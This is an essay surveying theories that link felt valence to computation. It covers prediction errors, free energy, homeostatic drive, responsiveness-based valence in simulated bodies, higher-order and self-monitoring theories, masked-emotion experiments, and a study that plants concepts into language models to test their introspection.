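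The system uses δ to correct its forecasts. With a learning rate of 0.5, the forecast in the corridor drops by half of 6, from 10 to 7. On the next run a negative error occurs earlier, on entering the corridor, where δ = 0 + 0.9 × 7 − 9 = −2.7. Over many runs the errors move back from the outcome to the first event that predicts it. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine cells in the midbrain behave much like δ. They fire more than usual when a reward is better than predicted, less when it is worse, and at their normal rate when it is as predicted.

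### Learning as feeling

*Why Learning Requires Feeling* (Berg, 2026) identifies valence with an error of this kind. Berg argues that anything that learns must have goals, act on them, evaluate the results and change its behaviour accordingly, and that the evaluation is the feeling. An observer would describe the system as computing an error, and the system would feel something good or bad, but these are the same process, just as heat is the motion of molecules. Berg excludes thermostats because they don't learn, but holds that a simple learning program would have a minimal sort of experience.

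Berg's main argument for treating evaluations and feelings as the same thing is that this is the simplest explanation. Both are positive or negative, come in degrees, and concern how things stand with a system's goals, so Berg thinks anyone who treats them as two things has to say why. Berg also argues that nobody can coherently separate the feeling from the evaluation, because a system that registers an outcome as bad for its goals and learns to avoid it already fits the description of a system that feels bad.

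The thermostat is a problem for this last argument. It registers whether the temperature is above or below its target, and Berg agrees that it feels nothing. So an evaluation can have a sign without being a feeling. Learning would have to supply whatever is missing, and it isn't clear that it does. James Grau and colleagues found that rats with a severed spinal cord learned to keep a hind leg bent when straightening it brought a shock. Unless the isolated cord has feelings of its own, it can learn from bad outcomes without feeling anything.

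The best evidence for the thesis comes from studies of mood. Robb Rutledge and colleagues asked people how happy they were while they played gambling games, and later repeated the study with more than 18,000 people. Happiness rose after results that were better than expected. But it also depended on how much people had recently expected to win, so even in these games happiness was not simply the difference between the result and what people expected.

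Berg puts more weight on placebo experiments. Ulrike Bingel and colleagues kept both the heat on people's skin and the dose of an opioid painkiller constant. Expecting relief doubled the drug's effect, and expecting the pain to get worse abolished it. This is strong evidence that expectation affects pain, but the effect is the opposite of what the formula predicts. Expecting relief raises V(s) and lowers δ, so people who expected relief should have found the same heat worse. Berg could reply that expectation changes the brain's estimate of the heat before any comparison takes place. That may well be right, but it would mean that the comparison did not reduce the pain.

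### A shock that comes as no surprise

Suppose that a tone always comes before a shock with a reward of −10. The first time, the animal's forecast is 0, so the shock gives δ = −10. After enough repetitions, its forecast during the tone is −10, so when the shock arrives δ = −10 + 0 − (−10) = 0. The error has moved to the tone, which comes without warning and gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × (−10) − 0 = −9. If valence were δ, the tone would feel awful and the shock would not feel bad at all. But an injection still hurts when people know exactly when it is coming, even though dreading it can be worse than having it.

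Berg accepts that a system that fully expects a large penalty still feels bad when it comes, because the penalty thwarts one of its goals. On this view, the feeling depends on how the outcome relates to the goal, not on how surprising it is. This correctly implies that an expected shock feels bad, but it changes the theory. If the goal is to avoid shocks, comparing the outcome with the goal gives about −10 every time, which is the reward r and not the prediction error δ. The evidence from dopamine cells supports δ rather than r, since a fully predicted reward leaves their firing unchanged.

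The shock also conflicts with Berg's claim that there is no feeling without learning. An animal that forecasts the shock perfectly has nothing to learn from it, but the shock still hurts. A defender could say that no real shock is perfectly predictable, because its timing and strength always vary a little. But this would leave only a small error, which would not explain why the pain is large. Some other learning system in the brain might still have something to learn from the shock, but then valence would not be a single error.

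### From the direction of a gradient to good and bad

Berg also argues from the way artificial neural networks learn. During training, a loss function measures how far the network's output is from the target. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers) changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient, which shows which way to move each parameter to reduce the loss. A loss value alone, such as 0.3, doesn't give that direction. Berg concludes that learning needs a sign, positive or negative, and that this sign can't be separated from feeling good or bad.

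Training by backpropagation needs the gradient's sign because it gives the direction in which to change each parameter, but the sign doesn't show whether the network is doing well or badly. Suppose a network has one parameter, w, and a loss of (w − 3)². The loss is 4 both when w is 5 and when w is 1, so the network is doing equally badly in both cases. But the slope, 2(w − 3), is +4 in the first case and −4 in the second, so the algorithm lowers w in one and raises it in the other. A large network has billions of these slopes at every step, some positive and some negative.

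The sign of δ is a better candidate because δ is positive when things go better than forecast and negative when they go worse. The sign affects which actions the system will repeat. This leaves open whether it also makes the outcome feel good or bad, which is the question the thesis was meant to answer.

### Falling surprise and growing confidence

Other theories identify valence with the speed at which some quantity is changing. Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, start from the idea that the brain constantly predicts its own sensations. Free energy measures how badly those predictions are going. It is the sum of two parts:

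F = divergence + surprise

Free energy is the sum of surprise and divergence. Surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability the brain's model gave the sensation, so a sensation with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6. Divergence is how far the brain's current beliefs are from the best ones its model allows. Joffily and Coricelli define valence as −dF/dt, the rate at which free energy is falling, which fits the pleasure of finally getting a joke. They also distinguish emotions by whether the change is speeding up or slowing down. An accelerating fall corresponds to hope, a slowing fall to happiness, an accelerating rise to fear, and a slowing rise to unhappiness. Relief and disappointment correspond to the turning points.

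Their simulations suggest why the brain might compute such a rate. Over 320 plays, simulated agents estimated a slot machine's chance of paying out. The chance was 50 per cent for the first 100 plays, then switched between 90 and 10 per cent every 20 plays, and then the first 100 results were repeated. An agent that ignored valence settled on an estimate of about 50 per cent. Another became less sure of its estimate whenever valence was negative, and so gave more weight to recent results. It followed the changes much as a more complicated agent did that explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was, and the rate would be just as useful for this if nobody felt it.

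A bad event that someone fully expects is again a problem for this definition. Joffily and Coricelli imagine a pedestrian who sees a cyclist approaching and becomes certain of being hit. The collision fulfils a prediction, so it should be pleasant. They answer that the brain makes predictions at several levels. The bicycle moves as expected, which is pleasant at one level, but the injury violates a more abstract expectation of walking down the street safely. They add that a test of the theory must assume that the person's brain has a particular model of the world. This is reasonable if the experimenter specifies the model in advance. Otherwise, the experimenter can too easily find some expectation that an unpleasant event violated.

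The appeal to levels also doesn't explain pain that lasts. Someone with chronic pain may still expect, at some level, to have a healthy body. But if that expectation is no more violated today than yesterday, free energy isn't rising, and on this account the pain should be neutral.

In 2021 Casper Hesp and colleagues proposed that valence reflects changes in confidence in one's own way of acting. They simulated an animal in a T-shaped maze that first learned which arm to choose and then had to cope when the arms were reversed. Its confidence in its plans rose while they worked and fell when they stopped working. The proposal explains frustration well, as well as the satisfaction of a job that is going well. It is less convincing for a burn, because someone can be completely confident that they should hold the burn under cold water and still be in agony while doing it.

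Two recent models adapt these ideas to everyday situations. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) defines a simulated driver's valence as the actual value of its situation minus the value it expected. Valence became negative when an oncoming car swerved into the driver's lane, and positive when the car stayed in its own lane, because the driver had allowed for a swerve. When another car gave way at a junction as expected, valence stayed neutral. A neutral response to an expected event seems right for a driver's mood, but this definition, like δ, would also make an expected pain neutral.

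*Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* (Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025) models the feelings of two people who are interacting. Valence depends on the gap between a person's state and what they expect of themselves, multiplied by how much that gap matters to their identity. The model then adds a fraction of the earlier valence, so a bad feeling can outlast its cause. If the fraction is 0.8 and no new gap appears, a valence of −10 becomes −8, then −6.4. This looks like a fading bad mood, but a toothache that stayed at −10 would need a new gap at every moment.

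### Closing a bodily deficit

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, begin with the body's needs. They assume that temperature, blood sugar and other bodily variables each have a set point, and they define drive, D, as the body's distance from its set points:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current level of one variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n are constants that determine how steeply drive grows. The reward of an outcome is how much it lowers drive.

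With a single need, and with n = 4 and m = 2, drive is the square of the deficit. A meal of 2 units eaten at a deficit of 10 lowers drive from 100 to 64, a reward of 36. At a deficit of 3, the same meal lowers it from 9 to 1, a reward of 8. With no deficit, the meal raises drive from 0 to 4, so the reward is −4. This explains why food is worth more to a hungry animal and becomes unwelcome once the animal is full.

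Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal rewarded only for improvements has no reason to starve itself so that it can enjoy eating, provided that later rewards count for less. The behaviour that brings the most reward is then also the behaviour that keeps the body closest to its set points, with later deviations counting for less too. Without this discounting, the animal could let any need grow and make up for it later without losing any total reward.

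The reward usually comes before the body has absorbed any food or water, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates the benefit from taste. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals readily pecked a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that delivered the same amount directly into the stomach, even though that also quenched their thirst. Calorie-free sweeteners are rewarding because they taste as if they will meet a need, although they don't. To explain why people keep eating very tasty food when they are full, Keramati and Gutkin add a term that doesn't depend on need.

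Keramati and Gutkin define reward as the number that drives learning, and they don't claim that pleasure consists in it. If reward were felt pleasure, that extra term would mean that some pleasure doesn't come from closing a deficit. They also note that drive can be treated as a kind of surprise, because a body far from its set points is in a state that such animals rarely occupy. This connects their theory with free energy, but their theory uses needs in place of general expectations about the world, so it doesn't imply that a correctly predicted collision is partly pleasant.

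### Responsiveness as a measure of how well things are going

Balduzzi's model, from October 2026, also defines valence as a rate but uses no set points. Valence is the rate at which the system's responsiveness changes. Each of a system's actions, from moving a limb to firing a single nerve cell, depends on internal settings such as the strengths of its connections. A table called the Jacobian, J, records how much each action would change if each setting changed slightly. Its size, ‖J‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. In a dead system, nothing responds, so every entry is zero.

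Balduzzi uses the logarithm of this size, λ = log ‖J‖, which falls towards minus infinity as the size approaches zero. The same loss therefore matters more to a system that is already weak. A drop in size from 5 to 4 lowers λ by 0.22, while a drop from 2 to 1 lowers it by 0.69.

Valence is the part of the change in λ that comes through the system's internal signals:

v = Σ (∂λ/∂uₖ) × (duₖ/dt)

Each uₖ is one such signal, such as the activity of pain receptors, a signal of the energy reserve, or a forecast of that reserve. The first factor is how much λ would change if only that signal changed, and the second is how fast the signal is changing. If each extra unit of a pain signal lowers λ by 0.5 and the signal is rising by 2 units a second, its contribution to valence is −1 per second. Changes in λ that don't come through these signals are not felt. Balduzzi explains that general anaesthesia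 is not terrible because the drug acts directly and no internal signal tracks the loss of responsiveness, even though few things reduce responsiveness as much or as quickly.

On this account, only a self-sustaining system can have valence. Its ability to respond must depend on something like an energy store or living tissue that can run down and that its own actions affect.

Valence also divides exactly between parts of the body, with each part counting according to its share of the total. Halving the responsiveness of one location out of 32 equal ones lowers λ by about 0.012, while halving all of them lowers it by 0.69. A small injury can therefore hurt badly only if its signal affects the rest of the body. The same division explains why hunger is hard to locate, since a hunger signal scales everything equally, while a pain signal has its greatest effect at the injury.

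Some ordinary experiences don't fit the definition easily. Panic seems to make people more responsive, but it feels dreadful. Balduzzi distinguishes the breadth of a system's responsiveness from arousal, so panic may feel bad because it limits people's responses to a few things. Falling asleep is harder to explain. The body's fatigue signals reduce responsiveness, which should be unpleasant, yet people enjoy drifting off after a long day. Perhaps relief from tiredness outweighs the loss of responsiveness, but the model has no term for that relief.

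### Cutting and faking the body's signals

Balduzzi tested the definition on simple simulated bodies. A small neural network determines what each part of the body would do in ideal conditions, and other factors scale this activity up or down. Two of these factors work through internal signals, one from the energy reserve and one from the pain receptors. Each part's activity also falls directly when energy is low or its tissue is damaged. Balduzzi ran the experiments on ten random versions of the model.

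In the hunger experiment, Balduzzi stopped the body's actions from refilling its reserve. As the reserve ran down, valence became more and more negative. When Balduzzi also froze the reserve signal at its last value, the reserve ran down exactly as before but valence stayed at zero. In another run, the reserve was at its normal level, but Balduzzi set the signal to half that level. Valence dropped at once and recovered when the false signal stopped. The false hunger did some real harm, because the body became less active and foraged less. Both cases have human parallels. People with long-standing diabetes can lose the warning symptoms of low blood sugar, and ghrelin, a hormone that signals an empty stomach, increases people's appetite.

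The pain experiment used a body with 32 locations and damaged one of them. With the pain system intact, valence became negative, and the effect was concentrated at the injury. Without pain receptors, the body lost more tissue but valence stayed at zero, as in people born unable to feel pain. Balduzzi then left the receptors working but removed their effect on responsiveness. The body still withdrew from the damage, and valence was again zero. Balduzzi compares this with pain asymbolia, but concedes that the match is loose because patients with asymbolia often fail to withdraw. Artificially activating the receptors made valence negative without any damage, as in phantom limb pain.

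These results were inevitable because a frozen signal has a rate of change of zero and so, by definition, contributes nothing to valence. Balduzzi acknowledges that the results of the hunger and pain experiments follow from the definitions and from choices made by hand. The same is true of a third experiment, in which a meal had more than ten times as much effect on a nearly empty reserve as on a full one. The experiments usefully show that one formula can cover many conditions, but a critic of the formula could have predicted every result.

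### What the simulated body learned

Other experiments gave the body something to learn. In one, a cue came five steps before a drain on the reserve. When Balduzzi fitted the body's forecast to predict the drain, valence became negative at the cue in all ten versions. A false cue caused a dip in valence, then relief when no drain followed. When the body had to learn the forecast from nothing, valence gradually moved to the cue, much as δ does. But the same forecast error had a larger effect on valence when the reserve was low, so valence was not simply δ. A supplementary experiment rewarded the body for an action that used up energy. Valence stayed near zero while the reserve was ample and became clearly negative once the action had drained it to a set minimum.

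In one experiment, Balduzzi first set the effects of pain by hand, so that pain signals reduced activity throughout the body. The body lost tissue as a result, because it also withdrew more weakly. Balduzzi then let a learning algorithm choose how pain signals should affect activity at the injury and elsewhere. The algorithm was set to preserve the body's energy and tissue, regardless of how the body felt. The body learned to use the injured part less and to rest as a whole. It lost less tissue than an untrained body, and the more energy a repair needed, the more it rested and the more negative its valence became. Balduzzi had fixed the form of the response, but learning determined its direction and strength, although guarding of the injured part reached the limit the model allowed.

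The body learned that rest is useful, and more useful when an injury is more harmful. The claim that resting hurts comes instead from the definition, which counts any signalled loss of responsiveness as negative valence. Someone who rejects the definition can still accept the result as an explanation of when rest is useful. The account does predict, however, that a strain should feel less bad, or even good, when the best response is more activity and the body can sustain it. Balduzzi gives exercise as an example.

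In this version, an injury had some negative valence even without pain receptors, because repairs used energy, which lowered the reserve signal. Balduzzi counts this as hunger, not pain.

Balduzzi also tried having the algorithm maximise λ itself, including the part that the pain signals control. The body then learned to become more active everywhere when injured. By the model's measure the injury felt good at first, but the body was using up its reserve and destroying the damaged tissue. When the reserve collapsed, the body's valence fell far below that of the other bodies. Balduzzi calls this system a wirehead, a term for something that stimulates its own reward signal instead of getting what the signal normally stands for. If the definition is right, injuries come to hurt when a system learns to look after its body, and training it to feel good instead can lead it to destroy that body.

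In the last experiment, food was scarce. Balduzzi connected the hunger signal to the pain response and let learning determine whether hunger strengthened or weakened it. In all ten versions, the body learned to rest less when it was both hungry and injured. The negative valence due to pain receptors shrank, but the total hardly changed, because the harm from the injury now appeared as deeper hunger. The hungry body also lost more tissue. Balduzzi compares the learned connection with a circuit that Amber Alhadeff and colleagues found in mice, in which nerve cells that sense hunger suppress inflammatory pain.

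### Pain that stays the same

Definitions based on a rate naturally explain relief. When a cramp begins to ease, it feels better at once, even though the muscle is still worse off than before the cramp. But these definitions have trouble with steady pain. In Balduzzi's formula, a constant signal contributes nothing to valence, however strong it is.

Balduzzi agrees that pain that persisted while its signals stayed constant would count against the theory, but replies that the signals may not stay constant. Weak continuous pain tends to fade, and stronger continuous pain tends to get worse because the pain pathways become more sensitive. Total responsiveness doesn't have to keep falling either, since unfelt processes can restore the responsiveness that felt ones reduce.

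This would be hard for the body to sustain. Suppose a toothache has a valence of −0.01 per minute and stays equally bad for a week. The felt changes in λ then add up to about −100. Unless unfelt processes offset almost exactly that amount, responsiveness would shrink by a factor of more than 10⁴³. The pain signals or their effects would also have to keep growing all week, although nerve cells can fire only so fast and sensitisation must level off. More likely, the signals and their effects level off while the tooth goes on hurting. This would be hard to prove directly, because an experimenter would have to record every relevant signal. But steady pain is so common that the theory needs better evidence that the signals behind it never level off.

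The expected shock and the steady toothache are difficult cases for a similar reason. How bad a pain feels seems to depend at least partly on how bad things are now, not only on whether they are changing or were expected.

### Byrnes's two signals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who models how the brain learns, avoids both problems by separating pleasure from value. In this account, innate circuits produce a pleasure signal, which is negative for displeasure. Another part of the brain learns to guess how good each thought or plan is. The brain combines the two in a weighted average to produce a value signal, which determines whether the person keeps the thought or acts on the plan.

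Suppose someone feels cold and thinks of going upstairs for a jumper. If the pleasure signal is −2 and the learned guess is +5, their equally weighted average is 1.5. The person goes upstairs without enjoying it, which is a simple case of wanting something without liking it.

The weights depend on the situation. During a massage, the pleasure signal dominates and the learned guess adjusts to match it, so the idea of another massage is attractive the following week. During work on a maths problem, the guess dominates, and the brain corrects each guess using the one that follows it. This correction follows the formula for δ with a reward of zero and no discounting. In Byrnes's account, then, prediction errors train the guesses but are not pleasure.

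A fully expected shock can therefore produce a pleasure signal of −10 every time, even when the guess needs no correction. A steady toothache can keep the signal low for a week. Accounting for both cases is a considerable advantage over identifying pleasure with δ or with a rate.

One objection is that the joy of a discovery or of an email from a close friend doesn't seem to come from innate circuits. Byrnes replies that the circuits are innate but many of their inputs are learned, so they can respond to what a person is thinking. This makes the theory flexible, and Byrnes's main constraint on it is that genes must be able to build the circuit. Byrnes also gave perhaps a 30 per cent chance of coming to see the account as importantly wrong within a year or two. Even if the account is right about which signal corresponds to pleasure, it doesn't explain why that signal feels like anything.

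### Trained AI systems

Berg and Balduzzi draw opposite conclusions about artificial intelligence. Every step of training a neural network computes an error relative to a goal, so on Berg's thesis, training already causes experience on a huge scale. Large language models can also adapt to new information during a conversation while their parameters stay fixed. Berg cites evidence that this adaptation works like a form of learning, in which case using the models might cause experience too. Balduzzi holds that language models have no valence because they run on an external power supply that nothing they do affects, and they have no internal signal for when it is running low.

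For Berg, evaluating results and learning from them is enough for a system to have valence. Balduzzi also requires the system to have something of its own that can run down and that it can act to maintain. Both can accept that training computes errors and that a language model has no body to look after.

Berg also suspects that training is mostly a negative experience, because each step starts from what the network got wrong. This doesn't follow even if the thesis is true. A network whose loss falls from 3 to 2 is improving, and subtracting a constant from every loss would change which losses are negative without changing the gradient.

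A fully paralysed patient on a ventilator and a feeding tube seems to be a counterexample to Balduzzi's requirement, because the patient can suffer although machines and nurses keep them alive. Balduzzi can reply that the patient's brain still regulates hormones and blood vessels, and that nerve impulses count as actions. The requirement also has some support, because the creatures we think can feel all maintain themselves. But most of them also learn, so they give us little help in deciding whether self-maintenance or learning matters.

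A robot could meet both conditions. Balduzzi excludes one that works at full strength until its battery runs out, even if it recharges itself. But a robot would count as self-sustaining if a signal of its charge gradually made it more or less responsive and it had learned to recharge. Berg would then expect it to have feelings while it learned, but Balduzzi would first ask whether its parts interacted closely enough to make it a single subject.

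## Whether a system can detect a feeling and know that it is one

If valence is a quantity that the brain computes, a bad pain might be a value such as −10. A second circuit in the same brain could detect this value, but nothing in the number marks it as a feeling, since a thermometer or a bank statement could show the same number. Finding the right quantity would therefore not explain how a creature knows that it is in pain, rather than just that some variable is low.

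The computer scientist Drew McDermott, in *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, thinks part of this puzzle is easy. A tax program can tell dividend income from tax-free bond income even when the amounts are equal, because different parts of the program process them or because each number has a label. A brain could tell pain from warmth in the same way. But the tax program has no feelings, so sorting signals correctly is not enough to make them feelings.

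Some theorists think a state is felt when the system monitors itself and represents itself as being in that state. On this view, having a feeling is very close to knowing that one has it, although the two seem to be different. A baby with colic is in pain but probably doesn't know that it is having an experience.

### A summary sent back to the planner

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, describes a mind with a planner, the part that thinks up plans and chooses between them. An injury turns the planner away from plans that lead to more harm, and makes it hurry and consider more drastic options. Ruthenis holds that neither change is felt. If an engineer rewrites the connections of an idle neural network and then runs it, the network behaves differently but cannot detect the change.

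To feel the change, the mind needs something like a sense organ directed at itself. This mechanism detects what the injury has done to the planner and sends the planner a summary, along with information from the eyes and ears. The planner can then take its own condition into account. For Ruthenis, the feeling of pain is this summary, and a mind without the mechanism could be in pain without experiencing it.

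Ruthenis thinks the mechanism evolved because it helps creatures plan around their own states. People who know they are angry can wait until morning to answer an email, even though a furious reply seems sensible at the time. People who know that severe pain makes it hard to concentrate won't plan to do difficult mathematics while in agony.

McDermott describes a similar loop in perception. A stick half in water looks bent, and a person can know both that it is straight and that it looks bent. A simpler system could correct the error without registering how the stick looked. Archer fish spit at insects to knock them into the water, so they have to aim through the surface. McDermott suspects that their visual system makes the correction without giving the fish access to the signal as an appearance.

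This is a plausible account of why some creatures keep track of how things look and feel to them. The claim that everything before the summary is unfelt has less support. The idle network couldn't detect the engineer's changes because it wasn't running, whereas pain changes a planner while it is running. On the view that the disrupted planning is itself the feeling, an unmonitored planner could feel pain without knowing it.

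Ruthenis also has to say which summaries count as feelings. A laptop measures its processor's temperature and slows down when the processor gets too hot. Ruthenis excludes simple programs that track their own state because they are not agents, but this means self-monitoring is only part of what makes a state felt.

### Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts

The best-known philosophical theory of this kind is David Rosenthal's higher-order thought theory. A higher-order representation is a state that represents another of the system's own mental states. According to Rosenthal, a pain is conscious when the person thinks they are in pain and the thought doesn't seem to them to rest on inference. The requirement about inference excludes cases like a patient who accepts his therapist's conclusion that he is angry with his brother but doesn't feel angry. He thinks he is angry, but he knows he got that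 thought from the therapist, so on Rosenthal's theory his anger isn't conscious.

Rosenthal uses the example of someone with a headache that lasts all afternoon, who may stop noticing it during an absorbing conversation and notice it again afterwards. Rosenthal thinks the headache continued without being conscious. Others would say that it stopped hurting for a while, or that it went on hurting faintly. The person can't tell which is right, because they can only compare the times when they noticed the headache.

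Rosenthal also argues that the concepts in the higher-order thought help determine what a feeling is like. He points out that people who learn new words for wines often find differences between wines that once tasted the same. But learning may also change how the brain processes taste, so the example doesn't show that the thought is responsible.

Critics ask why a thought about a pain should make the pain conscious, when a thought about a stone doesn't make the stone conscious. Rosenthal answers that the thought doesn't change the pain, because a pain's being conscious is just the person being aware of it in the right way. This answer is consistent, but it makes the theory better at explaining when people are aware of their pains than why that awareness is so unpleasant.

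### Feelings as the output of a comparison

The philosopher Joëlle Proust links feelings to self-monitoring without requiring a system to have thoughts about its feelings. In Proust's account, a feeling is the output of a control loop's comparison between an observed value and an expected one, and it reflects how far apart they are. People feel too cold, for example, when their temperature falls below its expected level. Mental work produces such feelings too. Someone who can't remember an actor's name may have a strong feeling of knowing it, and that feeling is a fairly reliable sign that they will remember it.

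Proust thinks such feelings have a simple format. They present something as good or bad to some degree, now or soon, and they motivate some action. Having such a feeling doesn't require the concept of a memory or a feeling. Proust cites evidence that animals unable to think about minds can monitor their own perception and memory as reliably as people do. In some experiments of this kind, monkeys allowed to skip difficult trials tend to skip the ones they would have got wrong.

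Proust's account does better than Rosenthal's theory at separating having a feeling from knowing that one has it, because a monkey can act on uncertainty without any idea that uncertainty is a state of mind. But Proust accepts that some comparisons produce no feeling, including those inside single cells and those that correct a movement under way. The account describes what felt comparisons are for and how they affect the body, but it doesn't explain what makes them felt when others, such as a thermostat's, are not.

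### What would make one bit hurt

Suppose the summary in Ruthenis's account is a single bit, with 1 for "pain active" and 0 for "no pain". One reader of the account asked what would make the 1 hurt rather than look red or smell sweet. A longer summary seems to raise the same question, since it is only a longer string of ones and zeros.

Ruthenis replied that the answer depends on how the system interprets the bit. A brain could have a one-bit input in place of an eye, with wiring that turns a 0 into a stored picture of a dog and a 1 into a stored picture of a cat. When a 1 arrives, the planner receives the cat picture. A one-bit pain channel would likewise call up a built-in idea of what being in pain is like. The pain would be crude, with no difference between a headache and a burn.

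The reply is partly right, because the way a system uses a bit can explain why the bit counts as pain and not as red. A car's dashboard may have identical lamps for low oil and an open door. One is an oil light because of the sensor it is connected to and what drivers do when it comes on. If a mechanic swapped the wires, the same lamp would indicate an open door. Similarly, a 1 that makes an animal stop what it is doing, guard a leg and give up food for relief has a good claim to be a pain signal, while a 1 that only helps the animal tell ripe fruit from unripe does not.

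Ruthenis's reply doesn't explain why the bit feels like anything, because it relies on a stored idea of how pain feels, and that feeling is what the reader wanted explained. If we leave out the stored idea and keep only the bit's effects on the animal, we are left with functionalism, and it no longer matters much whether the bit summarises the planner's own state or simply reports damage to the leg.

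McDermott's account predicts that explanations will run out at this point. Suppose a robot can judge how similar colours are but has no access to the measurements behind its judgements. If someone asks how it recognises green, it can only answer that green things look alike. If it had access to the measurements, it might see colours as strings of bits, but it still couldn't say how it told a 1 from a 0, and each digit would seem to have an indescribable quality of its own.

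McDermott says something similar about unpleasantness. A robot searching a burning building for a baby may have to ignore its heat sensors for a while, but their readings keep drawing its attention as something to escape. If we ask why it dislikes extreme heat, it may have no further reason to give, because a creature that could question all its preferences would never act. He concedes that this explains at most one dimension of an experience.

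He concludes that any intelligent robot with a model of itself would believe it had feelings it could not analyse, and that consciousness is nothing more than having such a self-model. He compares the felt quality to a character in a novel. A brain state that represents greenness doesn't have to be green, just as a book about Godzilla doesn't have to be taller than a building.

This is a good explanation of why feelings are hard to describe. It would also explain why people kept finding feelings mysterious even if they were only computation. The disputed step is from believing that one is in agony to being in agony, and McDermott acknowledges that the evidence for it doesn't exist yet. That evidence would have to come from a science that could explain everything people say about their sensations in computational terms, and even then Harnad could ask why any of that computation was felt.

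A system can therefore know that something is a feeling in the sense that its self-model correctly groups certain states together as feelings. A system that had this self-model but no pain would still say, as most people would, that it has better evidence than this, namely the pain itself.

### False alarms and endless monitors

If a state is felt because the system represents it, the representation might be wrong. Dental patients sometimes complain that the drill hurts even when the nerve in the tooth is dead or numb. Rosenthal suggests that they feel fear and vibration and mistake these for pain. After the dentist explains this, the drilling tends to stop seeming painful. In Rosenthal's view, someone who thinks in the right way that they are in pain has the same experience whether or not the pain exists.

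Ned Block objects that the pain then seems to contribute nothing to the experience. If the thought alone is enough for the whole awful experience, it is hard to see why theorists should say that the thought makes a pain conscious. The dental case also has a simpler explanation. The patients may have felt only fear and vibration, mistaken that feeling for pain, and so called it pain. Their complaints can't show which explanation is right, because the patients would say it hurts in either case.

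Self-monitoring may also lead to an infinite regress. If a pain is felt only when another state represents it, that state may need a third state to represent it, and so on. Rosenthal avoids this by denying that the higher-order thought has to be conscious. In his view, it becomes conscious only when people introspect, for example by deliberately considering how aware they are of a pain. Ruthenis assumes that the brain works out further levels only when it needs them.

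McDermott argues that a complete self-model is impossible. A robot that tried to predict its next move by simulating itself in full would have to simulate itself running the simulation, and it would never finish. Any usable self-model must therefore leave things out. These replies stop the regress, but Rosenthal's implies that a felt pain consists of an unfelt pain and an unconscious thought about it, and his theory doesn't explain why the combination should hurt.

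### Infants, animals and dreams

Newborn babies and mice behave as though they feel pain, but they probably don't think that they are in pain. Rosenthal replies that the thought can be very simple and needs only a minimal idea of oneself and of the state. McDermott allows that some animals may have self-models without language.

Ruthenis accepts a harsher conclusion and suspects that hardly any animals plan well enough to use a self-summary. Ruthenis proposes testing whether an animal can take account of how it will behave in different emotional states when it makes a plan. This test would be interesting, but it looks more like a test of what animals know about their feelings than of whether they have them, since a horse that can't plan for its own panic can still panic. The case that a baby with colic is in pain is also much stronger than the case for any of these theories, so a theory that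 implies otherwise is probably wrong.

Dreams raise the same difficulty for adults. People in a nightmare rarely reflect on their state of mind, but the terror is vivid. Ruthenis answers that the sleeping brain keeps producing summaries and storing them in memory, and the planner gets them after the person wakes up. But if a feeling has to reach the planner, the nightmare wasn't frightening until the person woke up. If the summary alone is enough, feelings don't need the planner that was supposed to receive them.

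### Acting on an emotion without feeling it

Self-monitoring theories imply that an emotion could affect what people do without being felt. Many experiments have shown that people can be unaware of what caused an emotion. *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior* (Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, 2005) tested whether people can also be unaware of the emotion itself. In the experiment, thirsty people drank more after being shown hidden happy faces.

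The participants thought their task was to say whether faces on a screen were male or female. These faces had neutral expressions, but just before each one appeared, the computer flashed a happy, angry or neutral face, which the visible face then masked. According to Scientific American, there were 39 volunteers and each hidden face lasted about a twenty-fifth of a second. The volunteers then received a lemon-lime drink. The thirsty ones drank more than twice as much after happy faces as after angry ones. In a second study, very thirsty people who had seen hidden smiles were willing to pay up to three times as much for the drink as those who had seen hidden frowns. Winkielman and colleagues again found no change in how people said they felt.

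The result is striking, but the groups were small. If the 39 volunteers were divided evenly between three kinds of face and two levels of thirst, each group had six or seven people, and a few who drank a lot could have made a large difference. A later study, *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, supports part of the finding, though it is not an independent replication because Winkielman worked on both. Emotional faces and pictures again shifted consumption in the expected direction, while emotional words tended to shift it the other way. Hidden faces and visible but unobtrusive ones did not differ significantly in their effect, which suggests that the effect is not limited to faces people can't see.

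Other researchers doubt that the hidden faces were really hidden. *Unconscious emotions mindless citations of questionable evidence* (2021), a post on the blog Replication Index, describes trying to hide smiling faces on computer screens and finding it impossible to stop people detecting them. It also describes failing to produce such effects on people's feelings, and having difficulty publishing those failures in the early 2000s. The post is about research on hidden emotional images in general, not the drinks experiment in particular, but it is still a reason to expect that the published studies look more consistent than the full set would.

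The questions may also have missed a faint feeling. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* reports that hidden emotional words changed the potency of people's mood but not how pleasant or unpleasant it was. In *Affective realism*, from the notes to *How Emotions Are Made*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett rejects the term "unconscious affect" for such results. She thinks people feel the affect but don't know where it came from or what it is doing to them.

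Barrett's reading would explain why a drink seemed nicer after a smile. Winkielman, who reads the reaction as unfelt, needs a reason to call it an emotion, since a change in how the brain values a drink would have the same effect. Rosenthal's theory is compatible with either reading, as are most of its rivals, so the experiment is weak evidence for self-monitoring.

### Planting a thought in a language model

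Nobody can set a person's inner state to a known value and then check whether they report it correctly, but experimenters can do something like this with language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. A model represents words and ideas as patterns of activity in its layers, and an experimenter can add a pattern to that activity while the model is running.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested several Claude models made by Anthropic, where Lindsey works. To find a model's pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey asked the model to talk about the word, recorded its internal activity just before it answered, and subtracted the average activity for other words. Lindsey then told the model that an experimenter might inject a thought, added the pattern to its internal activity, and asked whether it detected an injected thought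 and what the thought was about.

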